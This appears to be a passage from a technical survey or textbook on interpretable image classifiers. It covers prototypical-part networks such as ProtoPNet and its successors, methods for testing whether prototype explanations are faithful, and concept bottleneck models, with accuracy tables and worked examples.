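To draw a prototype, the program runs the prototype's training image through the network again and computes the similarity to the prototype at all 49 positions. It enlarges this 7-by-7 map to the size of the photograph by interpolation, keeps the 5% of pixels with the highest values and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses them. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 5% is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a 50-by-50 square. The rectangle can be much larger if the highest values lie in two separate places, because it also encloses everything in between. The same procedure marks the matching region in a new photograph.

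The network computes with the latent vector, not with this rectangle, which is an estimate of which pixels produced the vector. The similarity scores are exactly the numbers the network uses to decide, but the pictures printed beside them are less certain.

### What the first accuracy results showed

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species. Single models classified between 76.1% and 80.2% of the test photographs correctly, depending on the backbone. The largest drop in accuracy compared with an ordinary classifier on the same backbone was 3.5 percentage points, from 81.5% to 78.0% with ResNet-152. With the two oldest backbones, VGG-16 and VGG-19, ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary classifier, by 1.5 and 2.9 points respectively.

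Adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to that of some of the best classifiers of the time. The combined score is still a weighted sum of similarities, but it uses 30 prototypes per class instead of ten, so a reader has more patches to look through.

All these figures are for photographs cropped to a box around the bird. In *ProtoPNet*, the code package for the paper, Chen, Li and colleagues take the boxes from the dataset, where somebody had to mark them. On full photographs, three single models scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, about four to six points less than the same backbones on cropped photographs. The three combined reached 80.8%. ProtoPNet's loss function needs only class labels, but its best-known results also depended on the boxes.

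These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because backbones have improved so much, but they showed that a classifier can base every decision on a list of visible parts without losing much accuracy.

### Fewer prototypes and clearer ones

ProtoPNet's most obvious practical problem is its 2,000 prototypes. *This looks like what?* argues that many are redundant because every class gets a fixed number of them, even though some parts distinguish groups of classes rather than a single class. For example, several species of woodpecker have red on the head, and each needs its own prototype for it. The separation term makes these prototypes harder to learn because it penalises a prototype of one species for matching another.

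ProtoPShare (2021) lets classes share prototypes by merging similar ones. ProtoPool (2022) starts with a common pool and learns which prototypes each class should use. Sharing shortens the list of prototypes and can show what two species have in common. However, a match with a shared prototype doesn't identify a single species, so a reader has to look at the combination of matches.

ProtoTree (2021) replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. Each internal node tests whether a prototypical part is present and sends the photograph left or right until it reaches a prediction. A balanced tree with one endpoint for each of 200 species would have 199 tests, but each photograph would go through at most eight. An explanation can then be as short as a path through an identification key. But the path also depends on which parts are absent, such as a red crown, and an absence is hard to illustrate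 with a patch. ProtoTree also seems to suit some datasets much better than others. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison in which it reached 82.2% on birds, but only 58.9% on dog breeds and 17.5% on flowers.

*PIP-Net* (2023) addresses a different weakness of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Both encourage images of the same class to have the same prototypes, so they may learn one prototype for parts that look different. The paper illustrates this with simple clip-art pictures of two children, who are happy if the picture contains the sun or a dog and sad if it contains neither. A sensible model would have one prototype for the sun and one for the dog, but ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may learn a single prototype that covers both. The sun and the dog would then be close in latent space only because they lead to the same label.

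PIP-Net therefore first trains its prototypes without class labels, so that corresponding patches activate the same prototype, and then learns a sparse scoring sheet, in which most weights are zero. Because the remaining weights are positive, an image in which the network finds no familiar part gets almost no points for any class. The model can then abstain, whereas ProtoPNet always divides a total probability of one among the classes it was trained on. PIP-Net also uses a finer grid of 28 by 28 positions. It does not project its prototypes onto training patches, however, and Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) object in *ProtoQuant* that its learned vectors may not correspond to any real patch.

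ProtoConcepts (2023) illustrates each prototype with several patches instead of one, to make it clearer which property of a patch matters. If the patches show wings of different colours with the same pale bar, a reader can infer that the bar matters. The extra patches narrow the possible meanings, but the method does not state which one is right. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2022) instead builds each prototype from several smaller parts whose positions can shift with the bird's pose.

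ProtoViT (2024) applied part-prototypes to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and repeatedly update each patch's latent vector with information from all the others. In figures collected by Janusz and colleagues, ProtoViT scores 85.4% on birds, compared with 86.9% for an ordinary classifier on the same backbone. Transformers also make it less certain that a latent vector describes the part of the image at its position, because after several layers the vector at the position of the wing may contain information about the head.

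Even a small change to the similarity measure may matter as much as any of these architectures. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) took the original ProtoPNet, replaced squared distance with the angle between latent vector and prototype, and tuned the training settings automatically. These changes set new accuracy records for part-prototype models on CUB-200-2011 with several backbones. The two measures can disagree strongly. The vectors $(0.2,0.2)$ and $(0.6,0.6)$ point in the same direction, so their angular similarity is perfect, but their squared distance of 0.32 gives a ProtoPNet similarity of only 1.4. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, report that the angular measure also greatly reduces the sensitivity to training settings that had made ProtoPNet difficult to train. If careful tuning can make the oldest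 model the most accurate, some of the improvements credited to newer designs may also have come from tuning.

### Frozen backbones and ImageNet

Part-prototype models long did best on narrow tasks such as telling bird species or car models apart. Most earlier models either performed poorly on the standard ImageNet benchmark, which has 1,000 classes ranging from daisies to vehicles, or needed too much computation to train on it. ProtoQuant, by Janusz and colleagues, avoids much of that computation by keeping the backbone frozen.

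ProtoQuant first learns a codebook of prototype vectors shared by all classes, without using class labels. It assigns each patch vector to the prototype with the most similar direction and moves each prototype towards its assigned patches. In the second stage, the network makes the prototypes' activations at each position sum to one and keeps each prototype's highest activation in the image. It then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these highest activations, with non-negative weights.

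On ImageNet, ProtoQuant reached 77.9% accuracy with a ResNet-50 backbone, 82.9% with ConvNeXt-Large and 80.1% with a vision transformer. The ordinary classifiers scored 80.9%, 84.1% and 80.7%, so ProtoQuant's loss of accuracy on this broad task is now between 0.6 and 3 points. InfoDisent, an earlier model that also leaves the backbone frozen, was nearly as accurate as ProtoQuant with ConvNeXt-Large but reached only 67.8% with ResNet-50.

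Accuracy on this scale is a poor guide to how long the explanations are. On birds, ProtoQuant scored 87.8% when each class could draw on the full codebook. Keeping only the ten most heavily weighted prototypes for each class lowered accuracy to 67.2%, and further training raised it to 86.1%. Users who want explanations short enough to read therefore need the accuracy of the pruned model, since that is the model the explanations will describe.

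Janusz and colleagues describe the codebook as grounded in the training data, though this is true in a looser sense than in ProtoPNet. The codebook loss is smallest when each prototype equals the average of its assigned patches, and that average need not coincide with any of them. ProtoQuant illustrates each prototype with the nearest training patches, which resemble it but may not match it exactly.

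### Prototype collapse

Ten prototypes are of little use if they all show the same woodpecker's head, a problem researchers call prototype collapse. ProtoPNet's loss does little to prevent it, because the cluster term only requires each image to be close to one prototype, and no term requires prototypes of the same class to differ. Repeating a prototype can even lower the cross-entropy loss. If the head best distinguishes the species, ten copies of the head prototype multiply the evidence by ten, whereas a wing prototype may add less.

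Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*. Late in training, the latent vectors of images in the same class tend to converge to their average, an effect called neural collapse. If all the patch vectors of a class converge to the same point, the best direction for each of the class's prototypes is toward that point, so the prototypes become copies of one another. Earlier models added penalties for similar prototypes, but Jia and colleagues argue that the cross-entropy loss can outweigh such penalties.

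Their model, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), makes copies impossible. It requires the $K$ prototypes of a class to have length 1 and to be at right angles to one another. If they are the columns of a matrix $U$, the condition is

$$U^\top U=I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The set of all matrices that satisfy this is called the Stiefel manifold, and after each training step a correction returns the prototypes to it. A patch vector $f$ contributes $\sigma_k(U_k^\top f)^2$ through prototype $k$, where $U_k$ is the $k$-th column. Training can reduce the weight $\sigma_k$ to exactly zero, so that classes with fewer useful parts end up with fewer prototypes.

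Prototypes at right angles to each other are not necessarily meaningful. With prototypes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and equal weights, the patch vector $(3,1)$ scores $9+1=10$. Rotating both prototypes by 45° changes the contributions to 8 and 2, but the total is still 10. The class score is the same whether the prototypes represent "head" and "wing" or two mixtures of them, an ambiguity that also affects blocks of directions and unsupervised concepts. Jia and colleagues therefore add two penalties, one for responses that spread over the image and one for prototypes that respond in the same places. Squaring also removes the sign, so a patch vector pointing in the opposite direction gets the same score, which is odd for a measure of resemblance.

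The full version of AMP scored 88.4% on birds. Without the right-angle constraint, it scored 85.2%, and a measure of how consistently the prototypes find the same part fell from 76.8 to 65.0. This is good evidence that the constraint helps, but weaker evidence for the explanation in terms of neural collapse. The constraint separates only the prototypes, so if all the patch vectors of a class really converged to one point, the head and the wing would still have the same vector, and no arrangement of prototypes could distinguish them.

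OPAL, by Carretero and colleagues, fixes the prototypes before training. Each class has five channels of its own, each of which is a prototype. At every grid position, all the channels share a total activation of one. The network keeps each channel's highest value across the grid and scales the resulting vector $z$ to length 1. Each class $c$ has a fixed target vector $a_c$, with $1/\sqrt5$ in the class's five channels and zero elsewhere, and the class score is $-\lVert z-a_c\rVert$. Training has a single stage and uses only the cross-entropy loss.

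If one of the five channels responds and all others are zero, the distance to the target is about 1.05. The distance to every other class's target is 1.41, so the classification is correct, but by a modest margin. If all five respond equally, the distance to the target falls to zero. Training thus rewards the network for using all five prototypes, whereas one is enough to satisfy ProtoPNet's loss.

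It does not force the five channels to find different parts. If each channel had the value 0.2 at every position, scaling would still produce exactly the target vector, even though no channel would mark any part. Only experiments can show whether OPAL avoids this in practice. Carretero and colleagues show prototypes that represent distinct features, such as the ears of Abyssinian cats, and report that the prototypes become more redundant when the channels don't compete. With one prototype per class, the model was on average about one point less accurate than an ordinary classifier, but with three, five or ten it was more accurate.

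OPAL's class scores lie between −1.41 and 0, so with 200 classes the published formula cannot give any class a probability above about 2%. This does not change the ranking of the classes, but a user would have to rescale the scores before setting a rule such as "abstain below 50%".

ProtoPNet's original idea was to compare a new image part with a stored one. AMP and OPAL instead use directions or channels as prototypes, and their explanations show the training patches that activate these prototypes most.

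### Comparing reported accuracies

The three models from 2026 all report strong results on CUB-200-2011, but they compare themselves with different baselines.

| Source | Backbone | Ordinary classifier | Prototype model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-34, cropped photographs | 82.3% | ProtoPNet, 79.2% |
| Janusz and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | ProtoQuant, 87.6% |
| Carretero and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2% | OPAL, 85.6% |
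| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50 pretrained on wildlife photographs, cropped photographs | 85.1% | AMP, 88.4% |

ProtoQuant is more accurate than OPAL on the same backbone, even though OPAL beats its ordinary classifier by 1.4 points and ProtoQuant falls 0.8 points short of its own. This is largely because ProtoQuant's ordinary classifier is four points more accurate than OPAL's. Carretero and colleagues trained every model for 30 passes through the data with the same learning rate, and their ConvNeXt-Base classifier reached 82.1% on birds, below the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny. This suggests that the training schedule did not suit the ordinary classifiers well. OPAL outperforms ordinary networks under that schedule, but it may not outperform classifiers tuned as carefully as those in the ProtoQuant experiments.

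Reported results for the same model differ even more. For ProtoPNet on birds, Carretero and colleagues give 79.2% and Jia and colleagues give 84.0% with their wildlife-trained backbone. Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, obtained 22.4%. Their own model, which retrieves whole training images instead of parts, scored 68.7%, below the 74.1% they measured for ProtoViT. They followed each method's official training procedure but list the lack of a unified reimplementation among their limitations. Their ProtoPNet result is more than 50 points below the original, which reflects how they trained the model more than its architecture.

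A fair comparison uses the same backbone, pretraining, image size, cropping and tuning effort for every model, including the ordinary classifier. It also helps to tune for both accuracy and prototype quality. When *This Looks Better than That* did this, its prototypes improved substantially on the quality measures, and accuracy changed by between +1.3% and −1.5%.

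## Checking whether a prototype match is what it looks like

When an explanation shows a bird's head beside a prototypical head with a high similarity score, a reader will infer that the heads look alike to a person, that the marked pixels produced the score, and that the same prototype matches heads in other photographs. Any of these inferences can be false even when the network classifies the photograph correctly, so each needs its own test.

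### Similarity under noise and compression

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches with a high similarity score look alike to a person, and whether patches that look alike to a person get a high score.

They first trained ProtoPNets on the CUB-200-2011 birds and chose photographs that the networks classified correctly. For a photograph $x$ in which a head prototype matched the head, they searched for noise $\delta$ that would move the match to the stomach:

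$$\max_\delta\;\; s_{\text{stomach}}(x+\delta)-s_{\text{head}}(x+\delta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le \frac{8}{255}.$$

Here $s$ is the prototype's average similarity over the chosen grid positions. The constraint limits the change in each colour value to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people don't notice. The search adjusted the pixels in 40 small steps to increase the difference. In one example, the head prototype then matched the stomach more strongly than it had originally matched the head. The networks still classified all the altered example photographs correctly, so the output didn't reveal the change.

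To measure how often this works, the researchers tried to move at least one of the five strongest matches in each of 200 photographs to any other place. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93% with ResNet-34. Because moving one match out of five counted as a success, these rates somewhat overstate how often a typical match can be moved.

Someone has to calculate such noise for a particular network and photograph, so it does not arise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues also used noise of the same size to change the predicted class, and accuracy fell to 0%. Prototype matches therefore share a general weakness of neural networks, and the researchers acknowledge that this result is not very surprising.

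Their second experiment is more worrying for ordinary use. JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint traces. The researchers compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species to 20% quality and left the other 100 alone, as might happen if the photographs came from different sources. After training, they gave the network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs. The two versions look almost the same, but in the published examples the similarity scores were much lower without compression, and the strongest prototypes were often different.

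With ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 80.2% on a test set compressed in the same way to 44.8% on the original test set. The photographs of the 100 untouched species are identical in both sets, so accuracy on the other half must have dropped by about 71 percentage points. The network had learned to recognise those species largely by the traces of compression, but its explanations showed only matching parts of birds.

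The remedies reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Training on photographs with adversarial noise reduced the success rate of the first attack to 34% with ResNet-18 and 27% with ResNet-34, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, respectively. Compressing half of the training photographs at random, regardless of species, made the similarity scores much less erratic, though not completely steady. Accuracy on the original photographs was between 76.3% and 77.7%, at most two percentage points below that of networks trained without compression.

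Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They point out that people easily notice a head matched to a stomach, whereas in a medical image the same error could be mistaken for a discovery. Anyone with a trained model can repeat the easier half of their work by compressing or brightening the test images and comparing the accuracy and the leading prototypes before and after.

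### Which pixels produced the match

ProtoPNet draws patches as if each latent vector described the 32-by-32-pixel square at its position. But the vector's receptive field, all the pixels that can affect it, is usually much larger.

The architecture determines the size of the receptive field. A filter that is $k$ positions wide adds $(k-1)j$ pixels to the width of the field, where $j$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions. In VGG-16, one of the backbones used with ProtoPNet, the first two filters are three pixels wide, so the field grows from 1 pixel to 3 and then to 5. A pooling step then doubles the distance between positions, so each of the next filters adds four pixels instead of two. After 13 convolutional layers and five pooling steps, the field measures 212 by 212 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph.

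Pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually have the most influence, so the drawn patch is often roughly right, but the architecture does not guarantee this. A match drawn on a sparrow's wing may depend partly on the bird's head or the branch it sits on.

One way to check whether the drawn patch accounts for the match is to hide it and see whether the similarity falls, then change the rest of the photograph and see whether the similarity stays the same. Xu-Darme and colleagues (2023) compared the faithfulness and relevance of several ways of drawing patches for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They found that the models' own methods did not reliably mark the regions that mattered, and that other attribution methods did better. Sacha and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for spatial misalignment, their term for the mismatch between the drawn region and the pixels that matter. It uses adversarial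 noise to measure how much pixels outside the drawn region can change the match.

Adversarial noise shows the largest influence that the surroundings could have, which may be far more than they have in ordinary photographs. Hiding a patch comes closer to measuring its actual influence, but a bird with a grey rectangle on it is an unusual input, and the rectangle may affect the network's output.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, tried to prevent the problem during training. Early layers of a network have small receptive fields, so their latent vectors still describe particular places. They computed how similar every pair of positions is in an early layer and in the last layer, and penalised large differences between the two sets of similarities. Agreement between the layers (100% means identical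 patterns) rose from 12.4% to 70.8% with ResNet-34, but only from 9.8% to 30.5% with VGG-19. Some improvement was to be expected because the penalty targets almost the same quantity. Showing that the drawn patches became more accurate would require a test on the pixels themselves.

### Measuring consistency and stability

A few well-chosen pictures can make any prototype look as if it detects heads. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced two scores that use the annotations in CUB-200-2011, which mark the positions of 15 bird parts, such as the breast, back and legs.

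For each test photograph of a prototype's class, the program finds the point of highest similarity and centres a box of 72 by 72 pixels on it. A vector $o_j(x)$ records which parts lie inside the box for prototype $j$ and photograph $x$, with a 1 for each part inside and a 0 for each part outside. If $I_j$ is the set of test photographs of the prototype's class and $M$ is the number of prototypes, then

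$$a_j=\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}o_j(x),\qquad S_{\text{con}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb 1\bigl[\max_i a_{ji}\ge 0.8\bigr].$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A prototype thus counts as consistent if some part is in its box in at least 80% of the photographs, and the consistency score $S_{\text{con}}$ is the share of consistent prototypes. The stability score is the average share of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts after the researchers add random noise $\xi$:

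$$S_{\text{sta}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x\in I_j}\mathbb 1\bigl[o_j(x)=o_j(x+\xi)\bigr].$$

Suppose that a class has five test photographs and that one of its prototypes gives these results:

| Photograph | Parts in the box | Parts in the box after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | beak, eye | beak, eye |
| 2 | beak, eye | beak |
| 3 | beak | beak |
| 4 | beak, eye | beak, eye |
| 5 | wing | breast |

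The box contains the beak in four of five photographs, which gives 0.8, so the prototype only just counts as consistent. If a second prototype's box contains a wing three times and a tail twice, its highest value is 0.6 and it is not consistent. A network with only these two prototypes would have a consistency score of 50%. The first prototype's stability is 60%, because the parts in its box stay the same in photographs 1, 3 and 4. Photograph 2 counts as a failure even though the box still contains the beak.

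The scores are also coarse. The box in the example covers about a tenth of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph and can easily contain the beak, an eye and the throat together, so a prototype that scores as a consistent "beak" prototype may be responding to the colour of the throat. A prototype that always responds to empty sky would have a consistency of zero but perfect stability, because its box contains no parts before or after noise is added.

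ProtoPNet's consistency was between 15.1% and 31.6% on five backbones, so most of its prototypes did not match the same part from image to image. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the penalty for matching other species, which applies even when the species have nearly identical parts, such as the wings of Chipping and Field Sparrows. They also found that fitting ProtoPNet's last layer can give a prototype a negative weight for its own class, so that a better match lowers the score of the species it represents. When they let each class use only its own prototypes, with positive weights, consistency rose from 52.9% to 67.5% in their revised ProtoPNet with ResNet-34. Adding the penalty that aligns early and late layers raised it to 70.6%.

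Carretero and colleagues later took the same measurements of OPAL, their model with fixed prototypes. The table combines their figures with those for TesNet, which gives each class its own subspace of latent space, and for Huang and colleagues' final model with ResNet-152.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 16.4% | 23.2% | Huang and colleagues |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3% | 56.7% | Huang and colleagues |
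| ProtoPool | 35.7% | 58.4% | Huang and colleagues |
| TesNet | 48.6% | 60.0% | Huang and colleagues |
| PIP-Net | 49.8% | 89.7% | Carretero and colleagues |
| OPAL | 50.5% | 75.9% | Carretero and colleagues |
| Final model of Huang and colleagues | 62.1% | 70.8% | Huang and colleagues |
| LucidPPN | 71.2% | 66.3% | Carretero and colleagues |

Carretero and colleagues rank OPAL second on both scores, but their comparison leaves out TesNet and the model of Huang and colleagues, which is more consistent than OPAL. The first five rows from Huang and colleagues, including their own model, also use a different backbone, ResNet-152, while OPAL's main experiments use the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny. Even with this newer backbone and good accuracy, only about half of OPAL's prototypes match the same part in at least 80% of the photographs.

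Among the models that Huang and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones generally had higher consistency and stability, but the relationship is too weak for accuracy to replace measuring those two properties. When Carretero and colleagues removed the two components that make OPAL's channels compete and pick single locations, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but consistency and stability each fell by more than ten. LucidPPN, the most consistent model in the table, is about four points less accurate on birds than OPAL.

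Neither score measures how much prototypes change when a model is retrained. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProtoScore, a benchmark that does this for models whose prototypes represent whole inputs, particularly time series. ProtoScore trains more models under the same conditions, decodes their prototypes into inputs, and encodes those inputs with the backbone of the model being tested. The score is $e^{-\bar d}$, where $\bar d$ is the average distance between corresponding prototypes, so it equals 1 when the prototypes are the same in every run.

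On a set of heartbeat recordings, two prototype methods scored between 0.28 and 0.60 across training runs, equivalent to average distances of about 1.27 and 0.51. One of the methods scored only 0.28 to 0.46 across runs but 0.97 to 1.00 on a separate measure of stability under small input noise, so prototypes can be stable within one trained model and still differ noticeably in the next. The scores across runs are hard to compare between models because they depend on the scale of the latent space. Doubling all distances would turn 0.60 into 0.36 without changing which prototypes resemble one another.

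ProtoScore does not apply directly to ProtoPNet, which has no decoder, but one could make a similar comparison by running each prototype's training photograph through the backbone of a second network.

### Replacing bird prototypes with cars

Baniecki and Biecek tested visual plausibility more bluntly in *Birds look like cars*. They trained ProtoViT, the part-prototype model for vision transformers, to classify birds, then replaced every prototype with the most similar latent vector from a set of car photographs and adjusted the model again. The resulting explanations compare parts of birds with parts of cars.

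| Backbone | Bird prototypes | Prototypes from unfamiliar bird species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

The accuracies in the table are for classifying birds. With the best backbone, replacing the bird prototypes with cars lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, about as much as replacing them with birds from species outside the dataset.

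This is possible because the model computes only with vectors. If a prototype $p$ and its substitute $p'$ both have length 1, their cosine similarities to any latent vector of length 1 differ by at most $\lVert p-p'\rVert$. Replacing $p$ with a nearby vector from a car photograph therefore changes the similarities very little, whatever the car looks like, and retraining the last layer can compensate for some of the remaining difference. The vectors need to be chosen carefully, since accuracy was only between 68.6% and 77.1% when the researchers simply used car photographs for the projection step during training.

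Some of the matches look surprisingly reasonable. Black wings matched black car doors, and an auklet's eye matched a headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. Because of confirmation bias, a person who expects a match to make sense will find a shared colour or a round shape. Feeling that a match makes sense is therefore weak evidence that the person has found the property the model uses.

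The experiment shows that accuracy and plausible patches together do not establish that a prototype represents what it depicts. It does not show that the prototypes of honestly trained models are arbitrary, because ordinary projection takes each prototype from a training photograph of the correct class, whereas the researchers had full access to the model and deliberately chose other photographs. Anyone who saw the complete source images would notice the cars at once, though small patches are easier to mistake. The researchers tested one architecture and one pair of main datasets, so their expectation of similar results on other datasets remains a prediction. Their conclusion that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable" is stronger than this evidence supports.

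PIP-Net has no projection step, so it is safe from this substitution. But Baniecki and Biecek also showed that an attacker can train a prototype network to change its prediction when a hidden trigger appears, while its explanation still looks normal. They also could not reproduce PIP-Net's reported ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Their PIP-Nets for skin lesions and bone X-rays classified about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

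### Naming the property that matters

*This Looks Like That, Because...* (Nauta et al., 2020) clarifies ambiguous matches by changing one property of an image at a time, such as hue, contrast, shape or texture, and measuring how much the similarity to a prototype falls. If changing the hue lowers a similarity from 3.9 to 3.7 but distorting the shape lowers it to 1.5, the match depends mainly on shape. The explanation can then include this in words beside the patch. The test's reliability depends on the changes used. Distorting a shape also alters texture, and people may not recognise an altered image of a bird as natural.

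LucidPPN (2025) instead separates colour from other visual features within the classifier, so its explanation can attribute part of a match to colour alone. Its consistency score of 71.2% suggests that its prototypes refer to the same parts more reliably than those of most earlier models. Carretero and colleagues point out that this is probably because a separate model supplies masks of object parts during training, which has little to do with colour. The score therefore does not measure how much people gain from seeing colour separately. LucidPPN is 2.7 points less accurate on birds than the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny classifier in their comparison.

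### Removing prototypes that should not count

Sometimes a prototype clearly represents something the network shouldn't rely on, such as a watermark. A watermark is a confounder, a feature that happens to accompany a class in the training data without belonging to it. Setting the prototype's weight to zero removes it from the score, but the remaining weights were trained with it included and are poorly matched without it. ProtoPDebug (2023) lets a person mark prototypes to remove or keep, then retrains the network with additional loss terms. Retraining takes time, and the loss terms encourage the network to follow the person's choices but don't guarantee that it will.

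Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid retraining by preparing many good models in advance. A Rashomon set contains all models of a certain kind whose loss is below a chosen limit. Finding it for a whole neural network is infeasible, so their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and varies only the last layer's weights $w$. Near the best weights $w^*$, the training loss is approximately

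$$L(w)\approx L(w^*)+\tfrac12(w-w^*)^\top H(w-w^*),$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. All weights with a loss below the limit $\theta$ then form an ellipsoid around $w^*$. To remove prototype $j$, the program looks for points in this ellipsoid with $w_j=0$. If there are none, it reports that the prototype cannot go without exceeding the limit.

Two prototypes are enough to see how this works. Let both have a best weight of 1, let the loss be allowed to rise by 0.1, and let

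$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second at 1 would raise the loss by 0.5. Also raising the second weight to 1.9 would reduce that increase to 0.095, which is within the limit. The high value of 0.9 means the prototypes can largely replace each other. If that value were zero, adjusting the second weight would not help, and the program would reject the request. Donnelly and colleagues found a similar effect in a real model, where removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different.

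In a user study, they added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species and trained a ProtoPNet on them. Thirty-one people recruited online then removed the prototypes that focused on the squares. They removed 80.8 prototypes on average and took 33.6 minutes, of which 2.1 were computation. The researchers applied the same removals with other methods:

| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy, in percentage points |
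|---|---|---|
| Setting weights to zero | practically none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Setting weights to zero, then retraining the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

ProtoPDebug had the best average accuracy, but its results varied so much that some of its corrected models were far less accurate. Retraining the last layer was almost as accurate as Proto-RSet, but it could give weight back to the removed prototypes. In a separate experiment, fixing the unwanted weights at zero and optimising only the others also preserved accuracy, so the main advantage of Proto-RSet over that simpler method is speed.

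People can only remove a confounder they recognise. The coloured squares were easy to see, but nobody could have found the compression traces in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment by looking through patches. Proto-RSet also leaves the backbone unchanged, so a latent vector drawn at the wing may still contain information about a square elsewhere in its receptive field.

A second test used a classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion. Donnelly and colleagues judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either were not focused on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet rejected the removal of the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They count the rejection as protection against an unreasonable request. The drop could also mean that the model depends heavily on something that does not appear to be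 the lesion, and test images from the same collection cannot show whether other patients' images will contain it.

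## Building a classifier that predicts named concepts first

A matched patch doesn't show which of its properties counts, so readers of a part-prototype explanation often have to guess. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) uses properties that people have named in advance. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks. Their model has two stages. The concept stage $g$ turns an input $x$ into a list of concept scores, such as one for "spotted belly", and the output stage $f$ computes the answer from those scores alone:

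$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c).$$

To build this kind of classifier, a developer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to have one unit per concept, and trains each unit to match the labels for its concept. Only the training images need concept labels, because the model predicts the concepts in new images itself.

All information passes through the scores, but a score for "spotted belly" does not have to depend on the belly. In an example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang and colleagues hid parts of a hummingbird, and several scores for concepts about those parts went up. The model still named the species correctly.

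### Three ways to train the two stages

Each training example has an input $x_i$, concept labels $c_i$ and an output label $y_i$. Let $L_C$ be the total error on the concepts and $L_Y$ the error on the output.

Independent training fits each stage to the true labels:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_g\sum_i L_C(g(x_i),c_i),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y(f(c_i),y_i).$$

The output stage learns from perfect concept labels, but in use it receives predicted scores, with errors that it never met in training.

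Sequential training learns $\hat g$ in the same way and then fits the output stage to the predicted scores $\hat c_i=\hat g(x_i)$:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y(f(\hat c_i),y_i).$$

The output stage can now give less weight to a concept that the concept stage often gets wrong. But it may also adapt to the predicted scores and respond less well when a person replaces them with true values.

Joint training adjusts both stages at once:

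$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\bigl[L_Y(f(g(x_i)),y_i)+\lambda L_C(g(x_i),c_i)\bigr].$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count. A $\lambda$ near zero gives an ordinary network, and increasing it brings the result closer to sequential training. Because the output error also adjusts the concept stage, concept scores can shift towards whatever helps predict the answer, which encourages leakage. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ for X-rays and 0.01 for birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same values and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on them.

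### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested all three schemes on two tasks. In the first, the model graded the severity of knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 X-ray observations and ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the second, it identified the 200 bird species of CUB-200-2011 from 112 yes-or-no attributes. Crowd workers had labelled these attributes inconsistently, so the researchers gave every bird the majority value for its species. For example, if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, the researchers labelled all crows that way.

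| Model | Error in knee grade | Error in knee concepts | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

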